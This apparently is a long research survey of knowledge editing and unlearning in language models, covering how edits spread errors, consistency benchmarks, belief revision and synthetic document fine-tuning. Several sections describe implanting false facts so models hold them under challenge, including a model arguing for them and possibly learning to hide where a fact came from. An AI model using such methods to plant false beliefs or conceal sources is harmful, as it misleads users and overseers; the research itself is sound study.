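The largest study of popularity and damage is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They built FACTPROP, a graph of 100,015 entities and 432,562 facts with 39 relations. A language model proposed the facts, and the researchers kept only those they could verify in Wikidata. They also left out relations with several correct answers, such as a person's children, because a changed answer might still be correct.

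In FACTPROP, a fact is popular if many facts in the graph have the same object. (Paris, country, France) is popular because France is the object of many other facts, so the fact that a tiny village is in France is just as popular. The measure therefore does not count what the model knows about the subject. Its rank correlation with other measures of fame is low, at 0.24 for page views and 0.31 for mentions in a sample of Wikipedia.

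Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each experiment proceeded as follows:

1. They replaced a true answer with a plausible false one, for example changing the capital of France to Lyon.
2. They fine-tuned the model on 150 questions about the new fact, mixed with 400 questions about distant facts and 100 from other domains. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.
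3. They sampled up to 30 other facts at each distance from one to five links, where two facts are linked if they share an entity.
4. They kept the facts that the model had answered correctly before the update, and counted how many it now got wrong. They call this share the flip rate.

The update damaged facts at every distance. The flip rate was 36% across about 139,000 pairs of one updated fact and one tested fact, ranging from 21% in Gemma to 52% in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

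In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, whether the updated fact was popular or rare. Similarity between the entities' names explained very little of this. Pairs with almost identical names flipped 64% of the time, but they made up less than 1% of all pairs, and the overall correlation between name similarity and flipping was only 0.05. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, the average correlation was practically zero.

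#### Do updates to popular facts cause more damage?

Zhang and colleagues also report that updates to popular facts generally cause more errors elsewhere, most clearly in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their breakdown for that model doesn't support this. In the baseline for a later experiment, with ten updates in each group, the average flip rate was 80.5% after updates to popular facts and 85.1% after updates to rare ones. Rare facts have few neighbours, so their one-link results are unreliable, but without the one-link results the averages are still 78% for popular facts and 81% for rare ones. Ten updates per group are too few to show that updating rare facts causes more errors, but the results are a reason to doubt the general claim.

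The researchers suggest that popular facts share retrieval pathways with many other facts. They measured the models' attention to the entity in neighbouring questions before and after each update. In three models, attention changed more after updates to popular facts than after updates to less popular ones. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, the changes were 0.42 and 0.19. The difference was consistent only for facts one link away, and the measurement covers only the last full-attention layer, so the result is weak evidence for a mechanism that would affect facts five links away.

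The paper's summary also claims that a direct update changes popular facts more easily. The flip rates can't show this, because they come from facts that the researchers did not update.

#### Other explanations for the vulnerable facts

There is better evidence that facts with popular answers flip more often, since this happens in all four models. But the models don't necessarily store these facts in a more fragile way.

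One possibility is lucky guesses. A model that is unsure where a company is based may answer "United States", and it will often be right. Suppose that a model knows 50 of 100 facts whose answer is the United States and guesses the other 50 correctly. It also knows 50 of 100 facts with rare answers but gets the rest wrong, so only the 50 known facts enter the test. If an update destroys 20% of what the model knows and also changes its default guess, the results are:

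| | Correct before | Wrong after | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular answer | 100 | 10 known + 50 guessed | 60% |
| Rare answer | 50 | 10 known | 20% |

The update damages the known facts equally, but the popular answers look three times as vulnerable. The model may be guessing some of these popular answers, since models in the country comparisons discussed earlier tended to name the more frequent entity even when they hadn't learned the attribute.

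The relation could also be responsible. Countries are popular answers because many relations have a country as their object. Teaching the model 150 times that a city is in the wrong country may make it less reliable on all questions about countries. Comparing cities in France with cities in Luxembourg would help separate the effect of an answer's popularity from that of its relation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the two and call for tests that control for the relation.

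Much of the damage may have little to do with links between facts. In the baseline for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the flip rate was 79.6% for facts two links away and 74.6% for facts five links away. The researchers prepared 50 unrelated questions to detect a general decline but do not report the scores. LoRA changed only attention matrices, which the model uses for all its facts, so a general loss of recall would not be surprising.

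### Protecting popular facts

Whatever the explanation, Zhang and colleagues found a use for popularity. Their remedy, PopAnchor, adds a penalty for changing the model's output on a small set of prompts with popular answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{update} + 0.1 \sum_{x \in A} D_{KL}\big(P_{before}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{after}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the set of anchor prompts, which come from parts of the graph with no path to the facts near the update. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the updated model's predictions have moved from the original ones. The table shows flip rates in percent for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with 100 anchors.

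| Anchors | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Random | 82.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| Rare answers | 92.5 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.2 | 71.6 |
| Popular answers | 81.1 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Popular anchors had the lowest average, and as few as five of them helped, but two thirds of the tested facts still became wrong. Rare anchors also did better than random ones on average, which suggests that an anchor's value doesn't simply increase with its popularity.

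The researchers then made 100 updates at once from CounterFact and from MQuAKE, a benchmark for facts that depend on an edited fact. They tested only facts that shared no entity with the updates. In the table, similar anchors are questions that resemble the updates in meaning. Scores are again flip rates in percent.

| Updates and model | None | Popular | Random | Rare | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
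| CounterFact, Qwen 9B | 89.9 | 72.1 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 79.6 |
| CounterFact, Gemma 31B | 76.5 | 55.7 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 77.7 |
| MQuAKE, Qwen 9B | 89.7 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 50.7 |
| MQuAKE, Gemma 31B | 9.3 | 6.2 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 8.2 |

PopAnchor did best in all four tests. Without it, updates made Qwen lose about 90% of its correct answers, even though none of the tested facts shared an entity with the updates, which again points to general damage. Popular anchors may help mainly by protecting relations and default answers that many questions depend on. If so, they would work even if popular facts weren't stored differently from other facts.

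### Which results conflict

The table sets out what each group of researchers tested.

| Study | What counts as well-known | How they changed the answer | Outcome | Result for well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | Subject and original answer often appear together | New fact in the prompt | Target answer changes | Harder |
| Pan and colleagues | Page views of the subject | Fine-tuning, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | Target answer changes | Easier |
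| Ma and colleagues | Page views, Wikidata statements, paths to the answer | ROME, MEMIT | Change survives rewording | Harder |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Links of the subject | ROME | Other facts stay intact | More facts lost in total |
| Zhang and colleagues | Facts with the same object | LoRA fine-tuning | Other facts stay intact | Popular answers flip more often |

Most of these results are compatible. An edit to a famous person can easily change the target answer but still fail when the question is reworded. A ROME edit can also damage more facts when the subject has many of them, whether or not the subject has a popular answer for any relation.

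The results of Gottesman and colleagues and of Pan and colleagues can both be true because a famous subject can have obscure facts. France is famous, but the text may rarely mention it together with the answer to a particular quiz question. Familiarity with the subject may make a new fact easier to add, while a strong link between the subject and the old answer may make that answer harder to displace. Nobody has varied these two factors separately.

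The most direct conflict is between the results of Pan and colleagues and those of Ma and colleagues. Both tested MEMIT, measured fame by the subject's page views and checked whether the target answer changed. Pan and colleagues found that edits succeeded more often for famous subjects, while Ma and colleagues found that success declined slightly with fame. CounterFact's new answers are deliberately implausible, whereas the news quiz's are true. Storing more facts about a subject could make it harder to insert an implausible answer and easier to insert a true one. Testing true and false answers for the same subjects would show whether this explains the conflict.

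### Frequency or facts per subject

None of these five studies separates the effect of the number of facts per subject from the effect of frequency. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) varies frequency while keeping the number of facts fixed, but it tests removing facts rather than rewriting them. The researchers generated biographies of 10,000 invented people, described each person by the same six attributes, and gave some people ten times as many biographies as others. They trained small GPT-2 models on the biographies, then trained the models to stop answering questions about particular people.

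In a typical case, after the researchers tried to remove people's employers from the model, its accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare people. When they instead gave the model the start of a biography, it completed the employer correctly about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent people. The same pattern appeared in all four model sizes. The exception was training the models to answer "I don't know", which left their ability to complete the biographies almost intact for both groups. Frequency alone can therefore make a fact harder to remove, even when every subject has the same number of facts.

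Takahashi and colleagues come closest to running the missing test. Each fact in their data can be worded in 125 ways, and they trained their models on a fifth of all the sequences. If they sampled evenly, each fact appeared in about 25 training sequences, however many facts its subject had. Exposure per fact would then have stayed roughly constant while the number of facts per subject varied. They also edited the models after training.

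But the names of the densely connected subjects also appeared more often, which is unavoidable in this design because each sequence states only one fact. Researchers could run a second version in which every subject appears in the same number of sequences, so that the more facts a subject has, the less often each one appears. If the share of lost facts rose with the number of facts per subject in both versions, frequency alone would be unlikely to explain the losses.

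A rougher test would need no new training, because Ma and colleagues' edits already come with page views and statement counts for each subject. Researchers could compare subjects with similar page views but different numbers of statements, after removing names and identifiers from the count.

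## What makes an edited entity consistent

An edit can leave every other fact about an entity intact and still produce contradictions, because some of those facts ought to change. Consistency therefore has several layers, shown here for the edit "Paris is in Japan":

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| The same answer for every phrasing and name | The City of Light is also in Japan |
| Unrelated attributes stay the same | Paris still hosted the 1924 Olympics |
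| Implied attributes change | The national currency of Paris is the yen |
| The new fact works in longer inferences | A flight from Osaka to the city of the Louvre is a domestic flight |

The usual editing scores test rewordings and facts about other subjects, so they cover only part of the first two layers.

### The Paris edit has no single right answer

To test the third layer, someone has to decide what the edit implies. That depends on how Paris came to be in Japan.

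| | The city moved | The border moved | Paris was always a Japanese city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Asia | Europe | Asia |
| Longitude | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |
| Currency | Probably yen | Probably yen | Yen |
| Language | French, at least at first | French, at least at first | Japanese |
| Opening of the Eiffel Tower | 1889 | 1889 | Perhaps never |

Benchmarks differ on whether changing a city's country should also change its language. RAVEL's isolation test counts a changed language as damage when the country is the target. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) discusses moving Rome from Italy to France, and lists the language spoken in Rome among the facts that should change. If an edit moved Paris to Japan and the model switched the city's language from French to Japanese, it would fail by RAVEL's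 standard and pass by the other.

The same ambiguity arises in longer text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a MEMIT edit to the location of the Louvre. The researchers took 75 sentences that mention both Paris and the Louvre and generated the versions that the edited model would have produced. Other details changed along with the location. These changes could be side effects of the edit, or could reflect associations the model already had between places and details.

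### Editing as belief revision

Philosophers have for decades studied a similar problem, called belief revision, which is about what someone should give up when they learn something that contradicts their beliefs. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that knowledge editing inherits the difficulties of this problem.

Suppose a model stores the facts that Paris is in Europe and that all of Japan is in Asia. If an edit puts Paris in Japan, these can't both be true. Giving up the first puts Paris in Asia, while giving up the second extends Japan into Europe. Logic requires giving up at least one but doesn't determine which. The classical theory, called AGM after its three authors, recommends giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and information, but philosophers haven't agreed on a standard for identifying them.

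Another approach, from the philosopher David Lewis, is to ask which possible world is most similar to the actual one. Hase and colleagues object that similarity is often unclear. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, Canadian or something else, so nobody can say what probability an edited model should give to "Obama is American".

They also point out that an edit comes without a source or context. A person who reads "Paris is in Japan" would probably doubt it or think of a different Paris, but an editor doesn't allow the model either response. AGM similarly requires full acceptance of new information, according to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), though later theories relax this requirement. AGM also doesn't constrain how one revision should depend on earlier ones, so it offers little guidance for a series of edits.

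#### How much of the problem remains

The argument is strongest against invented edits. When a footballer really changes clubs, a researcher can look up what else changed. Hase and colleagues themselves suggest testing with facts that became true after a model's training, though they doubt that such facts represent every kind of edit people want to make.

Even for invented edits, some answers hold under every interpretation. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, then Paris is in Japan whichever name is used for it, and it is not in France. Tests could be limited to such cases, but they would leave out questions such as which continent Paris is on.

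A test could also accept any coherent set of answers. For example, Asia fits with a longitude of 140° east and Europe with 2° east, but Asia does not fit with 2° east, because no part of it lies that far west. Scoring answers together would avoid having to decide which coherent set is right, but the benchmarks described here score each answer separately.

Another reply is that counterfactuals don't rest on similarity. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) contrasts Lewis's account with one in which they rest on the mechanisms that produce events. On the second account, the consequences follow once the editor specifies what happened, such as a treaty that moved the border. This seems right, but it means the triple (Paris, country, Japan) is an incomplete edit request.

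#### An experiment with known right answers

To avoid the ambiguity, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the right response to an edit follows from probability theory. It has ten relations in five pairs, and in each pair one attribute makes certain values of the other more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. If $u$ is a possible school, the probability of occupation $o$ is

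$$p(o) = \sum_u p(o \mid u)\,p(u)$$

Suppose 80% of people from school A are architects, compared with 10% from school B. If an edit raises the probability that someone attended B to 95% and leaves 5% for A, the probability that they are an architect should be 13.5% (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8).

The researchers trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on 204 million tokens describing this world, then edited it with a small LoRA update. The edits nearly always worked on their own prompts, and facts about other subjects barely changed. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer for the dependent attribute, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time.

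Hase and colleagues used training documents that each grouped up to ten sentences around one subject, so clustered text alone is not enough to make a model update one attribute when another changes. However, they did not vary the grouping, and they tested only one editing method. The model also handled "and", "or" and "not" incoherently even before the edits. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

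### The RippleEdits tests

Cohen and colleagues turned the consequences of an edit into a benchmark, RippleEdits, with six criteria. They apply as follows:

| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation: facts that follow by a rule | If Paris is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, Paris is in Asia |
| Compositionality I: the new fact is the first step | The capital of the country that Paris is in is Tokyo |
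| Compositionality II: the new fact is the last step | The city where the Louvre stands is in Japan |
| Subject aliasing: other names for the subject | The City of Light is in Japan |
| Preservation: other values of the same relation | Giving the musician Prince a new sibling doesn't remove his sister Tyka |
| Relation specificity: the subject's unaffected relations | Prince's new sibling doesn't change his mother |

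The first example is false if the edit means only that the border moved. The researchers wrote the rules for 54 relations by hand and applied them to 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular entities. They counted an edit only if it worked on the edit's own prompt, and a test question only if the model could already recall the underlying facts before the edit.

In the original results, models handled aliases well, always scoring at least 86.8%. The other criteria were much harder. In GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 27% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each type of composition and on relation specificity. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. On random facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it averaged 82.5% across the criteria, compared with 48.7% for ROME.

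The researchers examined 200 of ROME's failures in Llama. The model kept its old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, for instance by calling the matter a mystery, and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

#### Frequent and rare entities

Cohen and colleagues also found that logical consequences were harder for popular entities. With ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for random entities but 5.5% for popular ones. Preservation, however, was easier for popular entities.

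The researchers suggest that edits to popular entities have more consequences. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score is the share of questions answered correctly, and more questions don't by themselves lower it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of facts. Popular subjects averaged 115 Wikidata triples, compared with 13 for random ones, but their Wikipedia pages also had over a hundred times as many views.

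### Where the scores stand now

Newer methods still struggle with these tests. Cao and colleagues used 120 edits to popular entities from RippleEdits, and obtained these scores in Llama 2 7B, in percent:

| Method | Edited fact | Aliases | Compositionality I | Compositionality II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99 | 73 | 20 | 4 |
| MEMIT | 98 | 79 | 18 | 3 |
| In-context editing | 93 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
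| MEGA | 82 | 64 | 7 | 25 |

The paper's own method, MEGA, adjusts the model's activations as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. MEGA does better on the second kind of composition but worse on the first.

In-context editing has gone from best to worst, probably because this version is different. Its prompt contains worked examples of when to ignore the new fact, and the model may have learned from them to ignore it whenever the edited name is missing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that RippleEdits scores are hard to compare when methods succeed on different edits, because each method's scores then cover a different set of questions.

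The UNIEDIT benchmark is stricter in another way, because one question can combine several steps, a reversed relation and an alias. Chen and colleagues found that ROME scored 51.4% on these questions in Llama 3.1 8B, while the unedited model scored 51.8%. AlphaEdit reached 55.1%, fine-tuning 69.0% and in-context editing 89.5%. In GPT-J, however, ROME improved on the unedited model, raising the score from 33.0% to 45.3%.

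Two-step questions remain difficult even for methods designed to help with them. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes writing the same fact into several layers, which raises ROME's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. This is a 96% relative improvement, which implies a rise from about 16% to 32%. *EtCon* (2025) adds a second stage of training after each edit and reaches 24.2% on two-step questions from MQuAKE, compared with 2.7% for a fine-tuning baseline.

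### Why a stored fact doesn't bring its consequences

Part of the difficulty exists without any editing. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li used their invented people again, this time to test whether models could work out answers from a stored fact. The models had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person and could recall almost every birth date and 98% of majors.

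They fine-tuned these models on questions about up to 50,000 people, such as whether someone was born in an even month, and tested them on the other 50,000. For some questions, they gave each of the 100 majors a number from 0 to 99, called its luckiness. In a second version of the training, half of the examples stated the relevant fact, such as "October", as a hint before the answer. In the test, the model had to write the hint itself. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on 50,000 people.

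| Question | Guessing | Answering directly | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| What is the remainder when dividing the major's number by 5? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| What is the difference between their majors' numbers? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

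There are only 12 months to classify as odd or even, yet direct accuracy was only 75.9% even with 10,000 people in the training data. Training on hints didn't help much when the model had to answer without one. The last column shows that the model had the fact and could learn the rule, but it rarely combined them before producing its first word.

Models did worse at the reverse task of identifying a person from their attributes. Even given all six, they almost never named the right person unless the training text had put attributes before names. A model edited to place Paris in Japan may therefore still leave it out of a list of Japanese cities.

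#### The edit can also be in the wrong form

Shi (2026) argues in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that editing adds a separate problem. After an edit to a person's citizenship, for example, the tests use the question "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" Fine-tuned models recalled the new country 97% to 100% of the time, and the unedited models knew 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the second step, such as the country's head of state. But fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered only 30% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 54% for the same questions with the original facts.

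Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the word "Japan" but doesn't make the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" represent Japan in the middle layers, where the second step begins. To test this, Shi replaced the fine-tuned model's state at that phrase with the unedited model's state at the new country's name in a neutral sentence. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%.

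The proposed method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce the right state in the first place. If $h$ is the state at a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" and $e$ is the unedited model's state on reading "This is about Japan", both in the same layer, the added penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{read} = \frac{\|h - e\|^2}{\|e\|^2}$$

A second penalty keeps the same relation unchanged for a few other people. With both penalties, accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 71%. On the first kind of composition in RippleEdits, LEGIBLE scored 49% to 63% in three models, while CaKE, which trains on written reasoning examples, scored 29% to 31%.

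Shi concludes that the model's reasoning is intact and that the fault is in how the edit writes the fact. The replacement experiment supports this for the second step, but the unedited models also fail on nearly half of their own chains, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed without any edits. LEGIBLE also solves only part of the consistency problem. In Qwen2.5, it preserved 66% of the tested facts that had the same relation but different subjects, which is more than fine-tuning's 42% but still a large loss. The main locality scores don't cover the edited person's other attributes.

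#### What reasoning models change

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did when they wrote their own hints. Writing out these steps should help with the fourth layer of consistency, as it helped Ravfogel and colleagues' toy models with multi-step questions.

But the model has to write down the new country first. Without that step, it may still answer "Europe" when asked which continent Paris is on. Writing more about Paris could also bring back old facts, since Ma and colleagues found that a passage about the subject weakened edits. Reverse search improves only if there is an intermediate step to write down. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by first writing the verse number, but most facts have no such index.

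These are predictions, because the main tests limit answers to lengths too short for reasoning. Cohen and colleagues allowed up to 20 tokens, and Shi allowed 10.

### How many facts have to agree

An entity with $R$ relations has

$$\frac{R(R-1)}{2}$$

pairs of attributes that could conflict. For the ten relations in the experiment by Hase and colleagues, that is 45 pairs, only five of which are directly linked. For the 54 relations in RippleEdits, it is 1,431. A single edit has to agree with only $R-1$ other attributes, but rewriting a whole entity involves all the pairs.

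In most pairs of facts about an entity, neither fact constrains the other. A city's population, for instance, does not determine its longitude. Finding the pairs that do constrain each other is hard, and Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that still needs someone to supply lists of facts to change and facts to keep. The paper reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the best earlier method on questions with two to four steps.

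The count also leaves out facts about other entities, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in, and the number of possible questions multiplies with each further step. Checking facts in pairs isn't enough either. Any two of the statements "Paris is in Japan", "Paris is the capital of France" and "every capital is in its own country" are compatible, but all three can't be true together.

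## Rewriting or removing everything a model knows about an entity

If someone edits an entity's facts one at a time, they have to check afterwards that all of them agree. Alternatively, they can decide on the whole altered world first and then train the model on text that describes it. This method is known as synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). For the Paris edit, it would work like this:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which Paris is in Japan. They might say that a treaty moved the border, that the city now uses the yen and that its people still speak French.
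2. Have a language model write thousands of varied documents that take this world for granted, such as news articles, textbook chapters and travel guides.
3. Continue training the model to be edited on these documents, with ordinary next-token prediction.

The description covers how Paris came to be in Japan and what else changed, which the triple (Paris, country, Japan) leaves out. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give a similar reason for using a description. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, someone would have to specify whether a year on Earth was still the same length.

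The documents resemble the text from which a model first learns about an entity. A typical document presumably states several related facts about its subject, and the wording and order vary between documents, as they do in the biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. This may help explain why SDF works, but it is an interpretation, because Slocum and colleagues did not vary the number of facts per document.

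### How firmly a model adopts a false fact

Slocum and colleagues tested SDF on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts, implanting one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
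| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the conversation. They used the most effective of 20 system prompts that another model wrote. AlphaEdit can only change simple associations, so they split each description into one-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit.

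One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests covered three properties:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't ask about it. The researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.
- Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact under pressure. They told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
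- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the false fact resemble those for true statements.

Models with the system prompt readily used the false facts in related tasks, but often stopped asserting them when challenged. SDF models also used the facts but mostly kept asserting them, and some generated arguments to persuade the opposing model that it was wrong. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Adding more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

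The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because many of the claims don't fit neatly into a triple. A description of one subject also produces many edits that name that subject, so key collisions may explain some of the failures.

Letting the reasoning model Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens also had almost no effect on six facts implanted with SDF. In one case, the model recalled that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Writing more about a subject therefore doesn't always bring back the old answer, although it often did in Ma and colleagues' conversations after MEMIT edits.

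To test how the model represented the implanted facts internally, the researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. But this also happened when the implanted facts were only supplied in the system prompt, so passing this test does not mean that an edit will persist under pressure.

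In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and looked for any single direction that separates false statements from true ones. The resulting probes detected most of the implanted false facts but missed all of those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model represents the fact as false, since the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does.

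Training failed mainly on the egregious facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when the researchers asked for the errors in a text. Its answer depended on the form of the question, which is a failure of the most basic layer of consistency. The probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer predicted success fairly well, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests.

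These experiments don't show that SDF can rewrite a whole entity. Most of the facts concern a single event or property, and the tests don't check the subject's other attributes. The description also includes some consequences of the fact, so the training documents may already have contained answers to some of the generality questions. That would be fine for an editor who only wants consistent answers, but the consistency would then come from the documents rather than the model's own inferences. In the artificial world of Hase and colleagues, where the model had to infer the consequences itself, it almost never did.

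### What the documents need

To find out what makes the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that contradicted the description in places, supported it only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". A language model then revised them to improve one quality at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the facts more directly helped substantially, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none.

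With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, making them more varied barely changed the answers to direct questions but made the model much better at using the fact in related tasks. This differs from the result with the biographies, where variety largely determined whether the model could answer direct questions at all.

Models generally needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to adopt a fact. This may partly explain why Mousavi and colleagues, who had fewer than 100 documents per entity, saw so little learning from real Wikipedia pages.

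A model trained on synthetic documents about a new fact may mention that fact where it doesn't belong. After training on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, one model brought up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this problem, as did starting every synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. Even with both measures, the model mentioned the implanted topic somewhat more often than before the training.

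### Moving the new fact into the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) avoids this by training a single model, a version of Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact in a marked part of its prompt. The training documents assume many different false facts, and each document is preceded by the fact it assumes. The model was then tested on facts that were not in its training documents. In one example, New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, so the model also has to change its estimate of the altitude of Canada's capital.

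An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and success rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

The new model also gave up the facts more easily than models give up facts implanted by ordinary SDF. In the push-back test, the user first asked whether the model was sure, then claimed to have checked authoritative references that contradicted the fact. The new model kept to the fact more often than the original model did with the same prompt, but less often than a model trained on that fact alone. Further training that rewarded the new model for not mentioning the prompt made it more resistant, but Sutradhar and Roger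 acknowledge that this may only have taught it not to reveal where the fact came from.

Ordinary SDF also left models less able to tell real entities from invented ones, whereas the prompt-conditioned model mostly kept that ability.

### Removing an entity without a list of its facts

Entity-level unlearning aims to remove every fact a model stores about an entity, for example because a person has asked to have their data deleted. Nobody has a complete list of these facts, so researchers first have to build one.

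For *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) built a dataset from Wikipedia. They chose 20 entities with very popular pages as targets and used GPT-4o to turn each paragraph into questions and answers. They did the same for 144 related people whose facts the model should keep. The dataset averages about 647 question-answer pairs per entity, and about 783 for each of the 20 targets.

They found that training only on what the model should forget badly damaged the knowledge it should keep. With one method, negative preference optimisation, the forgetting score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45.5 to 89.7, but its retention score fell from 51.2 to 0. When the training also included facts to keep, the model scored 82.6 on forgetting and 46.6 on retention. Their own method, which also limits how far the weights move, raised the forgetting score to 87.8 with the same retention score.

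A list from Wikipedia may include facts the model never learned and omit others that it did. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, therefore start with only a name and get the list from the model itself. Their method, MAGE, works as follows:

1. It queries the model about the person ten times and keeps the associated names and events that recur often enough.
2. It queries the model again about the person together with each of these associations, which gradually builds a network.
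3. It follows paths through the network to generate questions to forget, such as which artist released "Blank Space", and questions about related people to keep.

In a test with eight famous people and Llama 2 7B, MAGE's questions produced more forgetting in three of four training setups than either of two question sets built from Wikipedia. But in the setup with the most forgetting, the method damaged related facts, which it should have kept, almost as much as the targets. The score for related facts fell from 0.69 to 0.40, and the score for the targets fell from 0.68 to 0.33.

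When Li and colleagues varied the share of correct facts in the forgetting questions from 0% to 100%, the results barely changed. This fits the idea that removal acts on something common to all prompts about a person, since a false statement about Taylor Swift also contains her name. But the training method in this test removed rather little to begin with, so errors couldn't have reduced the effect much.

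### Giving every edit the same target

*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) adapts MEMIT's update for removal. The researchers collect facts about a person from Wikidata, turn them into prompts, add rewordings and select the prompts whose keys cover most of the variation. About 70 prompts per person are enough. The researchers give every prompt the same kind of new answer, such as "unknown".

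MEMIT on its own would still find a separate shift for each prompt, and these shifts could point in different directions. The researchers therefore add a penalty that keeps each new state close to the average of the earlier ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cons} = 0.05\,\Big\|(h_j + \delta_j) - \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k<j}(h_k + \delta_k)\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_j$ is the model's state at the name in prompt $j$, and $\delta_j$ is the shift for that prompt.

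The earlier formula for colliding keys suggests why this helps. It moves the output towards the mean of the $N$ targets, so if they are all the same, the shared target gets the full weight of $Nc/(1+Nc)$. With $c = 4$ and an initial output of zero, as before, the weights are:

| Edits to the subject | Each target, if all differ | One shared target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
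| 10 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The formula therefore implies that key collisions make a rewrite less effective and a removal more effective. Han and colleagues did not compare the two tasks to test this.

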